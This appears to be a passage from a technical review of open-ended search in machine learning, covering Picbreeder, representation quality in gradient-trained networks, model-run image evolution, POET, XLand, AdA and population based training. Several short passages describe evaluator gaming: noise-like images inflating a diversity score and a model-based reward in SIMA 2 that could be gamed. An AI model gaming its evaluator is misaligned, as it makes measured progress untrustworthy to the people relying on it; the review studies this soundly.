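The skull is good evidence that such routes exist. It is weaker evidence that they require less search, because the figure of 74 generations covers only the successful lineage and leaves out all the breeding that led elsewhere. At 15 images per generation, that lineage involved only 1,110 images, compared with 4.5 million in a single run of the 2011 experiment. But the average session on the site lasted about 22 generations, so if each of the 9,758 published images took one average session, visitors looked through about 3.2 million candidates in total. That is close to the number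 in one run, although the visitors' search produced a whole archive.

Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that visitors who came to Picbreeder with a specific picture in mind often found the site frustrating, and that re-evolving the skull image from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. In their view, this supports the argument, because even human judgement fails when people select towards a goal. They add that natural evolution has never produced the same organism twice in separate lineages, so it makes little sense to judge an evolutionary method by whether it can repeat a result. Someone who needs a specific image would still be better off with a method that can aim for it.

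### Gradient descent draws the skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train networks to reproduce the skull, the butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. The copies look the same as the originals.

Kumar and colleagues first had to change the network's structure. NEAT adds connections wherever they help, so a neuron near the input may connect directly to one near the output. When the researchers kept this wiring, randomised the weights and trained them to reproduce the skull, all three attempts got stuck. They then converted the network into ordinary layers, adding neurons to carry a value unchanged from one layer to the next. This layered network can compute exactly the same picture, and gradient descent, starting again from random weights, matched the target without difficulty over 100,000 training steps.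 Gradient descent also worked on networks that use only the standard ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

This is the best reply to the 2011 experiment. It kept the same target and still rewarded resemblance, but it used a different search method and network, and it succeeded. During training, the picture moved fairly directly towards the skull, without passing through a crescent or a dish. So a path of increasing resemblance does exist, at least in a layered network where gradient descent can adjust every weight at once. NEAT had to find improvements through random changes to small networks.

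Earle and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret in which quality diversity made evolution better at reaching known Picbreeder images. The target image stayed the same, but the search kept more kinds of candidates in its population.

### The same picture from different parts

Kumar and colleagues, who include both Stanley and Lehman, accept that gradient descent can produce a network that draws the skull, but argue that the network represents it badly. They call the result a fractured entangled representation, and hypothesise that training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce one.

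A strip of pixels shows what "fractured" means. Suppose the brightness at position x should be x², so that the strip is dark in the middle and bright at both ends. One network computes a·x², with a = 1. Another computes b·x² to the left of the centre and c·x² to the right, with b = c = 1. Both produce the same strip. Raising a to 1.2 brightens both ends equally, but raising b to 1.2 brightens only the left end, making the strip asymmetrical. The second network is fractured because it stores one fact, the shape of the curve, in two separate places.

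"Entangled" means that one part of the network affects features that should be independent of each other. In the network trained by gradient descent to reproduce the apple, for example, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem. A unified factored representation has neither fault, because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

The inside of a CPPN is easy to inspect because any neuron's output can be drawn as a picture, just like the output of the whole network. In the Picbreeder skull's network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull, the 12 layers before the output show irregular patterns, and the two sides match only in the final picture.

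Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time, with the others fixed, and drew the picture at each value. In the Picbreeder skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. A weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained skull network, the changes distort the picture and almost always break its symmetry.

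The paper's examples were chosen to show both networks at their best while remaining typical, and the full set is published. The paper also considers whether the gradient-trained network might be tidy in a way that can't be seen in single neurons, because each feature is spread over several of them. Redrawing each layer along its main directions of variation made the network look only slightly tidier. Changing groups of weights in random directions still distorted the gradient-trained skull and still produced orderly changes in the Picbreeder one.

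The difference between these networks is hard to dispute, but its cause is less clear. Kumar and colleagues think the order in which features evolved matters most, because the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they were skulls, so everything later was built on symmetry. They also think it probably helped that NEAT enlarged the networks gradually. They argue that having no goal matters more than using NEAT, citing the oversized networks of 2011, which NEAT evolved towards a target. But Woolley and Stanley reported the size of those networks and did not examine their internal structure.

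The test also favours the Picbreeder networks, because changing a weight at random is close to what NEAT did in every generation. Visitors could only select from the results, so a lineage whose altered copies kept producing incoherent images would have offered them little worth choosing. Gradient descent applied no such pressure, since it optimised only the image produced by the unaltered network.

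### Tests on other networks

Later experiments suggest that training on a fixed target does not have to produce tangled parts. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring inside the layered network, randomised the remaining weights and trained them by gradient descent. Some of the neurons then drew symmetrical, recognisable parts, though none of the networks was as clean as the original. They also developed a method that repeatedly removes neurons whose output nearly duplicates another's and retrains the rest. This method produced tidier networks than three standard ways of removing the same number of weights, but only near a particular number of layers, which varied by picture.

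To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the proportion of weights for which the model classified the changed picture as a skull. This procedure is repeatable and doesn't depend on a researcher's visual judgement, but it counts a weight that has no effect on the picture the same as one that opens the skull's mouth.

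Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and the target picture but added a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity. Training penalises the first network when the reconstruction is poor, which favours regular internal patterns. On the butterfly, successful networks had more symmetrical parts than networks trained the ordinary way. The method did not work from every random starting point, and the networks shown in the paper drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

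Stanley and Lehman also co-wrote the paper, which softens the earlier position. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that clean representations might require a search without a goal. Sheppard and colleagues now think gradient descent may be able to reach them with the right penalty. Their method still uses a fixed target, although the penalty changes as the second network learns.

They also used a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to test whether regular parts are useful. It had to learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96, by training on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks on this task typically memorise the training half quickly and learn to solve the other half much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, half of the runs had reached 99% accuracy on the unseen problems by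 step 98,000. Adding the best version of the second network reduced this to step 8,000, about 12 times sooner. These figures exclude the work of training the second network.

For large models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. They take this as a sign that it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 got both right, but its answers alone can't show whether the procedures had merged or more training had corrected the wrong answer without merging them. Studies that looked inside models give more direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite one of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which had learned many narrow rules for particular squares instead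 of the general rules of the game.

Sheppard and colleagues mention a more optimistic suggestion, made by Cammarata in 2026, that networks are easier to understand than people had thought. They respond that describing a network's parts does not establish whether those parts are good. Even a network in which every neuron had one clear job could be fractured, if several neurons did the same job in different contexts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) proposes a way to measure this fracturing in vision models. The method finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept in one setting and tests whether the same direction works in other settings. The score runs from 0, when the direction always carries over, to 1, when it never does.

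### Replacing the visitors with models

Human visitors made all the judgements on Picbreeder, so its results may be due more to their taste than to the lack of a goal. Earle and colleagues investigated this by rebuilding the site with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the visitors.

At the start of each session, the model saw 100 images from the shared archive and either chose one to branch from or started from scratch. It then selected parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations and published one result with a title. Earle and colleagues fixed the number of generations because models that could choose when to stop published almost immediately. Separate copies of the model rated the archived images, and the ratings influenced which images appeared in later sessions. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each setting six times.

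Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, describes the agents as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But according to the paper, the researchers instructed the model to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects, which is still a goal, though a much looser one than producing a particular skull.

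Earle and colleagues used four measures, all of which are better when higher, at least in principle.

- Recall takes 1,824 nouns and asks how well the best image in the archive matches each one, according to a model that compares pictures with words.
- Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread out by appearance.
- Semantic coverage does the same for one-sentence captions that a model writes for the images.
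- Tree balance is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

By default, the model could see one earlier step of its session, made all its own choices and had no assigned personality. Each of the other settings changed one of these defaults.

| Setting | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
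| All selection steps random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Ten earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session, plus a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
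| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

In the default setting, the model's choices made the images more recognisable than random choices did, but hardly more varied. The archives showed diversity collapse, filling up with near copies of a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Replacing a quarter of the selection steps with random ones increased the variety without reducing recall. Replacing more than a quarter made the images harder to recognise.

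Memory had an uneven effect on variety. A model that could see none of its earlier steps often published duplicates, and letting it see one reduced this. With ten, the archives became less varied again, and several runs produced large numbers of nearly identical soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when the model could see the whole session, but Earle and colleagues had also added an instruction to explain how each published image was new, so the improvement may come from the instruction rather than the longer memory.

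Another model wrote the personalities as one-line descriptions, such as a preference for images that evoke campfire smoke. With only ten personalities, each seemed to keep to its own part of the archive. One looking for the red of terracotta published a long series of plain reddish squares. With 100 or 1,000 personalities, an agent was less likely to find its own earlier work among the 100 images on offer, so it more often had to start from an image it would not otherwise have chosen, and visual coverage rose.

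The runs with 1,000 personalities matched the human archive on semantic coverage, but their images did not look as good, and between 10% and 20% of them were dense grey patterns that showed nothing recognisable. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like optical illusions for the models, which write a wide range of captions for them. If so, the measure counted noise as variety, and part of the apparent success is evaluator gaming.

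The figures for the human archive have no margin of error because there is only one Picbreeder, while each of the other settings ran six times. Another group of visitors might have produced a richer or duller archive, and might never have found a skull. Two lineages that both end in a car suggest what the models lacked. The human lineage goes from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model's goes from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car. Sakana AI concludes that people are better than the models at noticing a lucky accident and following it somewhere new.

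The model's capabilities do not explain this in any simple way. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to images of mushrooms.

One of the model-run archives contained a skull, cruder than the original. When Earle and colleagues changed its weights one at a time, the picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, unlike the one drawn by gradient descent. They found no weight that opened the mouth or closed an eye. Human taste therefore seems unnecessary for the smoothness, though it may matter for getting individual weights to control separate parts of the picture. The two skulls differ in both algorithm and goal, since NEAT evolved one without a target picture and gradient descent trained the other to match one, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The successful Crescent networks from 2011 would make a closer comparison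 with a Picbreeder original, since NEAT evolved both and they differ mainly in who or what chose the parents.

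## POET and worlds that grow harder with their agents

Novelty search changed how the robots were ranked but not the maze. A later method, POET, changes the surroundings too. It breeds obstacle courses, trains a simulated walking robot on each one, and adds harder courses as the robots improve. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, found that POET could solve courses on which direct training failed completely.

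### How a run proceeds

The robot is a two-legged figure, seen from the side, with motors at its hips and knees. A small neural network, the agent, reads the robot's sensors and drives the motors. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting or for using its motors heavily. Falling subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

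POET describes each course with a few numbers, such as the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths and the roughness of the ground.

1. Start with one pair, a flat course and an agent with random weights.
2. Train every agent on its own course. Each round takes one step of evolution strategies, with 512 altered copies of the agent.
3. At intervals, choose courses whose agents score at least 200 and make changed copies of them. One change might widen the largest gap by 0.4 units or raise the tallest stump by 0.2.
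4. Test each new course with a copy of its parent's agent. Discard the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
5. Rank the remaining courses by novelty, meaning how far their numbers lie from those of the five most similar courses, past or present. Starting with the most novel, give each course the best of the current agents, check the limits of 50 and 300 again, and add the course if it passes.
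6. Also at intervals, try every agent on every other agent's course, both as it is and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.
7. When there are more than 20 courses, retire the oldest.

Suppose an agent scores 320 on one new course, 180 on a second and 20 on a third. Only the second course passes step 4. Minimal criterion coevolution, an earlier method by Brant and Stanley, accepted a new maze only if some robot could already solve it. POET also accepts courses that no agent can solve yet, as long as one agent scores well enough for training to build on.

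POET's population of courses resembles the grid in MAP-Elites, with one agent per course instead of one per cell. But the designer of a MAP-Elites grid defines all the cells beforehand, while POET keeps adding courses. Each agent still optimises a fixed objective, its score on its own course, but the set of objectives changes as the set of courses changes.

### Training directly on the hardest courses

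Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents on them from random weights. They used evolution strategies again, with five runs per course.

| Course | Best score in five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Very rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

POET's agents scored above 230 on all five courses. The runs on the first three courses lasted up to 16,000 training steps, twice as many as an earlier researcher had allowed for the same kind of robot. Evolution strategies had done well on an easier, standard version of these courses, so the method can train agents to walk.

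The directly trained robots walked up to the first serious obstacle and stopped. At the wide gap, one of them put a foot into the gap and balanced there until time ran out. A robot that tried to cross would usually have fallen and lost 100 points, so standing still scored better than a clumsy attempt. This makes the score a deceptive objective, because a robot has to fall many times before it learns to score highly.

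The second control started with something easier, as a teacher normally would. The agent began on flat ground and moved to a slightly harder course whenever it scored 200. At each move, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or rose by one step towards the target course. Wang and colleagues report how close these agents came to the target instead of their scores. They graded each target by how many of three thresholds it met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, a maximum gap width of at least 6 units, and roughness of at least 4.5. The agents often reached targets that met one threshold, but failed on those that met two or three.

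The budget for this comparison favours POET, because each control run got only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and its direct ancestors. That count leaves out the branches that led elsewhere, as does the count of 74 generations for the Picbreeder skull. A full POET run trained up to 20 agents for 25,200 rounds, or about 500,000 training steps at most, and took ten days on 256 processor cores. The researchers also chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a course specified in advance, so these results don't predict whether it would solve a particular course that an engineer needs solved.

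### One agent's detour

Training can leave an agent with a habit that works on its own course but leaves little room for improvement. In one POET run, an agent on the flat starting course learned to move forward in a crouch. At round 400, POET created a new course with small stumps from this one and copied the crouching agent to it. The copy kept stumbling at first, but over several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

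Training on stumps led to a better gait for flat ground. At round 1,175, a copy of the upright agent returned to the flat course and beat the agent still crouching there. More training on flat ground then made the upright gait faster and reduced the motor effort it required. Given 3,000 rounds, the upright agent scored 349 and the crouching one 309. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off and trained the crouching agent on flat ground for another 3,000 rounds, its gait did not change substantially.

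The crouching agent had already solved the flat course, so this detour only improved its gait. The stronger evidence for transfer is that all three runs with it solved at least one course that passed all three thresholds, while none of the three further runs without it did.

In each of the three main runs, POET tested about 19,000 times whether an agent from another environment could replace the current one, and about half of these tests led to a replacement. Many of the winners were probably lucky, because the test was noisy. A stricter rule in the next version of POET cut the replacement rate from 50% to 22%, and the system reached the same difficulty and variety with about 80% of the computation.

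### What Enhanced POET changed

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) designed *Enhanced POET* to make the courses less dependent on the designer's choices. The original system measured novelty by comparing settings such as gap width, so a new kind of terrain would have needed a new measure. The new measure uses only the agents' performance, and a course counts as new if it ranks the agents in a different order than earlier courses do.

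An example with three agents shows the calculation. The ranks become 0.5 for first place, 0 for second and −0.5 for third.

| Agent | Flat ground | Slightly rough ground | High stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croucher | 290 (0.5) | 240 (0.5) | 60 (−0.5) |
| Walker | 270 (0) | 220 (0) | 110 (0) |
| High-stepper | 210 (−0.5) | 170 (−0.5) | 230 (0.5) |

The rough course lowers every score but keeps the order, so its distance from the flat course is zero. The course with stumps reverses the order, so its distance from the flat course is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. In the real system, the list includes all current and past agents. The program first trims extremely high or low scores, because agents have little to learn from a course that they all fail or all master.

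Novelty search needed a designer to decide which features of behaviour mattered, and this measure avoids that choice. But on the original type of course, it took 82% more training steps than the measure designed for those courses to reach the same variety and difficulty.

Wang and colleagues generated the terrain with a CPPN, the type of network that drew the images on Picbreeder. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. It starts with simple slopes, and as NEAT adds neurons and connections it can, in principle, describe any landscape.

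To tell whether a run was still producing anything new, the researchers counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every agent the run had produced so far, and that some agent later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET it kept rising until the runs ended at 60,000, slightly more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. The researchers attribute the original's plateau to its limited range of obstacles. But Enhanced POET changed both the algorithm and the terrain, so the comparison can't show how much the terrain alone contributed.

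The 2020 paper repeated the direct-training experiment on 15 courses from five runs, with PPO, a widely used gradient-based method, as well as evolution strategies. Neither method could solve the courses from the last tenth of a run, so the failure of direct training was not specific to evolution strategies. Raising the landscape from flat to its full height in steps of 2% also did significantly worse than POET on these late courses.

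POET's agents remained specialists. In one run, no agent could solve most of the first 80 courses, and agents from later courses often failed on earlier ones.

### Novel and learnable

POET has "open-ended" in its name, but counting solved courses is only one way to judge whether it is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues propose a general definition of open-endedness based on an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as courses or agents, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for this observer if the series meets two conditions.

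- It is novel: for any t and any later T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops learning at some point will always meet something harder to predict further on.
- It is learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the series makes any later item easier to predict.

For example, an observer who has seen 10 courses might predict course 40 with an error of 3 and course 80 with an error of 5. The rising error is a sign of novelty. If the error for course 80 falls to 4 once the observer has seen 30 courses, the series is also learnable.

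A television showing random static fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and then has nothing more to learn. Switching repeatedly between unrelated random channels provides plenty of novelty but fails the second condition, because past channels don't help to predict the next one. Whether a series is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them.

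Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended for a human observer, at least for a while. They argue that random changes produce courses that are hard to predict, and that because each change is small, a course's ancestors are a good guide to its features. They base this on how POET works and don't measure anyone's prediction errors. The count in Enhanced POET tests something different, since a landscape could be new to every agent and still look to a person much like earlier ones.

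Taken literally, both conditions concern an endless series, which no experiment can check, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. The original POET stopped producing new solved courses after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET was still producing them at 60,000, but its creators expect it to stop eventually. The robot's legs limit how high it can step and how far it can jump, so at some point there will be no new landscape it can cross.

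### XLand and AdA

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind project to train a single agent that could handle a very large space of tasks. Each task combined a 3D world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to keep an opponent in sight.

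Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Before training the agent on a task, the program ran the task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that moved at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high but nearly always beat the random player, and the random player did badly. Attempts were scored from 0 to 900, and one possible setting required the agent to beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten attempts without ever scoring above 450. Population based training adjusted these thresholds as the agent trained.

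Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each learning partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the 11,746 test tasks, none of which it had seen in training. The rest were impossible for people too, for example because they required an unwilling opponent to pick something up. To earn some reward, the agent only had to meet its goal for one of the 900 time steps in an attempt. A stricter measure is the score that an agent exceeds on nine tasks out of ten. Removing the task filter reduced this score by about 65%.

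In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation it had never faced in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues caution that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may just have learned to throw objects around when nothing else worked.

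The later AdA (Adaptive Agent) had to discover some of the rules for itself. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules such as one that makes a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close, leaving a purple cube. These rules could be hidden from the agent. AdA had several attempts at each task, and it kept its memory when the world was reset between them. Its weights stayed fixed during these attempts, so any improvement came from what it remembered.

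Training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The better of the two selection methods kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. A new task replaced the archived task with the lowest estimate if its own estimate was higher. Regret is zero both for tasks the agent has mastered and for impossible tasks, on which no player can score. It can therefore replace POET's two limits with a single number, as long as the estimate is good. Both selection methods clearly beat drawing tasks at random.

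On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, extra attempts improved AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks, and both improved at a similar rate, although the people complained of lag in the game. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in the training worlds.

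AdA performed better when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, especially with a larger network. But Hughes and colleagues estimate that new abilities became rarer after about a month of training. They attribute this to both the limited variety of tasks and the size of the network.

### Language models as world builders

In more recent work, language models write the worlds. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a move from fixed environments to ones that change with the agent, for instance by adding tasks aimed at its weaknesses.

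*GenEnv* (2025) trains two language models together, one as the agent and the other as a simulator that sets it tasks of suitable difficulty. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that require long plans, the trained agent succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the model it started from. The starting model had no such training, so the gap includes the benefit of any practice as well as the benefit of adapting the tasks.

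*SimWorld Studio* (2026) isolates the first of these more cleanly. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, builds 3D scenes for a second agent to learn in, and uses that agent's results when building the next ones. The learning agent trains the same way whether the scenes change or stay fixed, and it did better when they changed. XLand's 65% is a more useful guide to the size of such an effect than GenEnv's figure, although XLand's figure compares filtered with unfiltered tasks from one generator.

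### Limits of the encoding

The main objection to all these systems is that a world can contain only what its designer's encoding allows. If the description of a course has no parameter for ladders, mutation cannot produce one. The original POET's plateau fits this objection, and so does AdA's failure with the tool. Wang and colleagues accepted the point in 2019, noting that difficulty could eventually "max out" because gap width and stump height had maximum values.

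One reply is to search a much larger space of environments. Jeff Clune, a co-author of both POET papers, proposed looking for a "Darwin-complete" space, meaning one that includes every type of environment. Program code comes close to this, since it can describe any world that a computer can simulate. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, 2026), language models write both the worlds and the agents' strategies as Python programs. The two sides play a game in which one gains what the other loses, so the world builder gains by exposing the agents' weaknesses. The worlds, which include city driving and mazes, became more complex over time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also generates training worlds as code and reports better results on a difficult benchmark. But a builder that gains only from the agent's failures could win with an impossible world, so this kind of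 game still needs something like POET's lower limit of 50.

A learned world model also replaces the environment's program with a neural network that predicts what an agent would see after each action. *SIMA 2* (2025) gives a preliminary example in which an agent practised in worlds generated by Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and then trained on its own attempts.

These methods greatly widen the space, but the training data may now limit it as the designer did before. A language model can in principle write any program, but in practice it will mostly write the kinds it has learned from. Hughes and colleagues argue more strictly that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset. They suggest that the model might get past this limit by recombining ideas while something outside it checks which combinations work. In *SIMA 2*, a reward model based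 on Gemini scores the agent's attempts, which makes evaluator gaming possible.

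## Population based training of neural networks

In XLand, population based training adjusted the thresholds of the task filter while the agent learned. It is more commonly used to choose hyperparameters, the settings of the training process. The best known is the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step. Engineers usually train with several combinations of these settings, each fixed before training starts, and keep the best result.

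Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed using selection to adjust hyperparameters, the settings that control training, during a single round of training. Many networks train at once by gradient descent, each with its own settings. At intervals, weak networks copy the weights and settings of strong ones, and the program then slightly changes the copied settings. The networks still learn only by gradient descent, and selection determines which weights to keep and which settings to train them with.

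### The loop

```
start N networks, each with random weights and settings
until training ends, for each network:
    train the weights by gradient descent for some steps
    measure the network's score
    if the score is in the bottom 20% of the population:
        pick a network at random from the top 20%
        copy its weights and its settings
        multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2
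return the network with the highest score
```

With one machine per network, this takes about as long as training a single network. The networks don't need to train in sync, because each machine can compare its network's score with the latest scores in a shared store. Other versions change the copying rule. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), for example, any network may be replaced at random, and better networks are more likely to be copied.

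Population based training can select networks by a different score from the one that gradient descent improves. Translation systems, for instance, train by predicting the next word, but researchers judge them by BLEU, which counts the phrases a translation shares with a human one. Selection can use BLEU even though it has no useful gradient.

### Four networks over two rounds

In this invented example, a round of training at learning rate r turns an error of e into (1 − r)² × e + 20r². A higher learning rate removes more of the existing error, as the first term shows, but adds more noise, which is the second term. Four networks start with an error of 100. After each round, the worst network copies the best one and then halves or doubles the copied learning rate.

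| Network | Rate in round 1 | Error | Rate in round 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 39.2 | 0.4 | 17.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 64.8 | 0.2 | 42.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 81.2 | 0.4, after copying A | 9.2 |

D was the worst network after round 1 and the best after round 2. Its final weights were trained at a rate of 0.8 and then 0.4, a schedule nobody had specified in advance. The best fixed rate for both rounds is about 0.62, which leaves an error of 10.9. A high rate helps while the error is large, but later its noise outweighs the benefit, so no single rate suits both rounds.

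### The results in 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the method on games, translation and image generation.

| Task | Networks | Measure | Comparison | Population based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 3D levels | 40 | % of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | % of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | % of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English to German | 32 | BLEU | 22.30 | 22.65 |
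| Small images | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

For the games, population based training was compared with random search, which draws settings at random and keeps them fixed. Both methods used the same number of networks and training steps. The translation baseline used settings that experts had tuned heavily, and the image baseline used the best of several hand-designed schedules. The gain in translation was small, but population based training found a learning-rate schedule much like the experts' own. The rate started low, jumped a thousandfold and then decayed.

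Two further tests on DeepMind Lab help explain the gains. In the first, networks that used the method's final settings from the start did worse than the full method, so changing the settings during training mattered. The second used 20 networks on four levels and switched off parts of the copying. Random search averaged 57.5% of the human score, copying only the settings 43.4%, copying only the weights 55.3%, and copying both 68.4%. Copying only the settings could have done so badly because a setting that suits one network's weights may not suit another's.

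The method also needs a fairly large population. With only 10 networks, it scored slightly below random search on two of the four Atari games. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend at least 20.

### Settings that pay too early

Selection compares the networks' current scores, so it favours settings that help immediately. For example, cutting the learning rate usually improves the score at once by reducing noise, but it also slows further learning.

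Suppose each network starts with 60 points of error that training can remove. A high learning rate removes 10 points per round but adds 30 points of noise to the score, while a low rate removes 2 points per round and adds 5 points of noise.

| Learning rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Low | 63 | 61 | 59 | 57 | 55 |
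| High, then low in round 5 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 23 |

The best plan is to keep the rate high for four rounds and then cut it. But a program that selects after every round discards the high-rate network after round 1, because its error is 80, compared with 63. After that, any network that tries a higher rate immediately looks worse and is likely to be discarded too. The objective is deceptive in the looser sense that Lehman and Stanley use, although the final score is a good measure.

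*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports the same pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A well-known hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high for the first third of training and then cuts it in three steps. Population based training started cutting it almost immediately. New networks trained from scratch reached 76.6% accuracy on the hand-tuned schedule and 71.7% on the one from population based training.

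### Judging networks by their prospects

Dalibard and Jaderberg's repair, FIRE PBT, gives some networks a fitness score that reflects where they are heading.

1. Divide the networks into sub-populations. One of them, the greedy group, selects on current scores as before. The others act as parent groups.
2. Let an extra worker, called an evaluator, copy the weights of a network in a parent group and the settings of the best network in the group below it, which may be the greedy group.
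3. Train the evaluator and record how quickly it improves.
4. Give the parent network a high fitness if its evaluator improves faster than other evaluators do from a similar score.
5. If the evaluator is clearly improving faster than the network whose settings it borrowed, copy the evaluator's weights to that network.

In the example above, an evaluator could copy the high-rate network after round 1 and train the copy at the low rate to reveal progress that noise had hidden. The copy's error would fall from 80 to 53 in one round, while the low-rate network would only reach 61.

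Networks trained with FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, almost as high as with the hand-tuned schedule. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end with the higher score. Each experiment with 50 workers took 200 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with about 4 for one ordinary training run. An engineer who already has a good schedule for this task would gain nothing from the method, but a new task may not have one.

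Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, wait longer before judging some of the networks instead of predicting the future. They split 32 agents into four groups, which perform selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps respectively. An agent in a faster group can copy both weights and settings from a slower group. An agent in a slower group can copy only weights from a faster one, so that a prematurely low learning rate doesn't spread to it.

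In tests on five simulated robots, ordinary population based training matched or beat random search on four of them after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, it was behind on four. On a two-legged walker, its score barely rose between those two points, from 3,822 to 3,870, while random search went from 3,309 to 7,005. The version with four groups reached 9,545. A short experiment can therefore be misleading about how well the method works in longer training. The 2017 comparisons gave the methods equal budgets, but they could only show which method was ahead when training stopped.

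### One surviving lineage

Copying also reduces the number of lineages. In the example with four networks, D's weights descend from A after round 1. If C then copies D after round 2, three of the four networks descend from A. A lineage that has died out can't return, so the number of original networks with descendants in the population can never rise.

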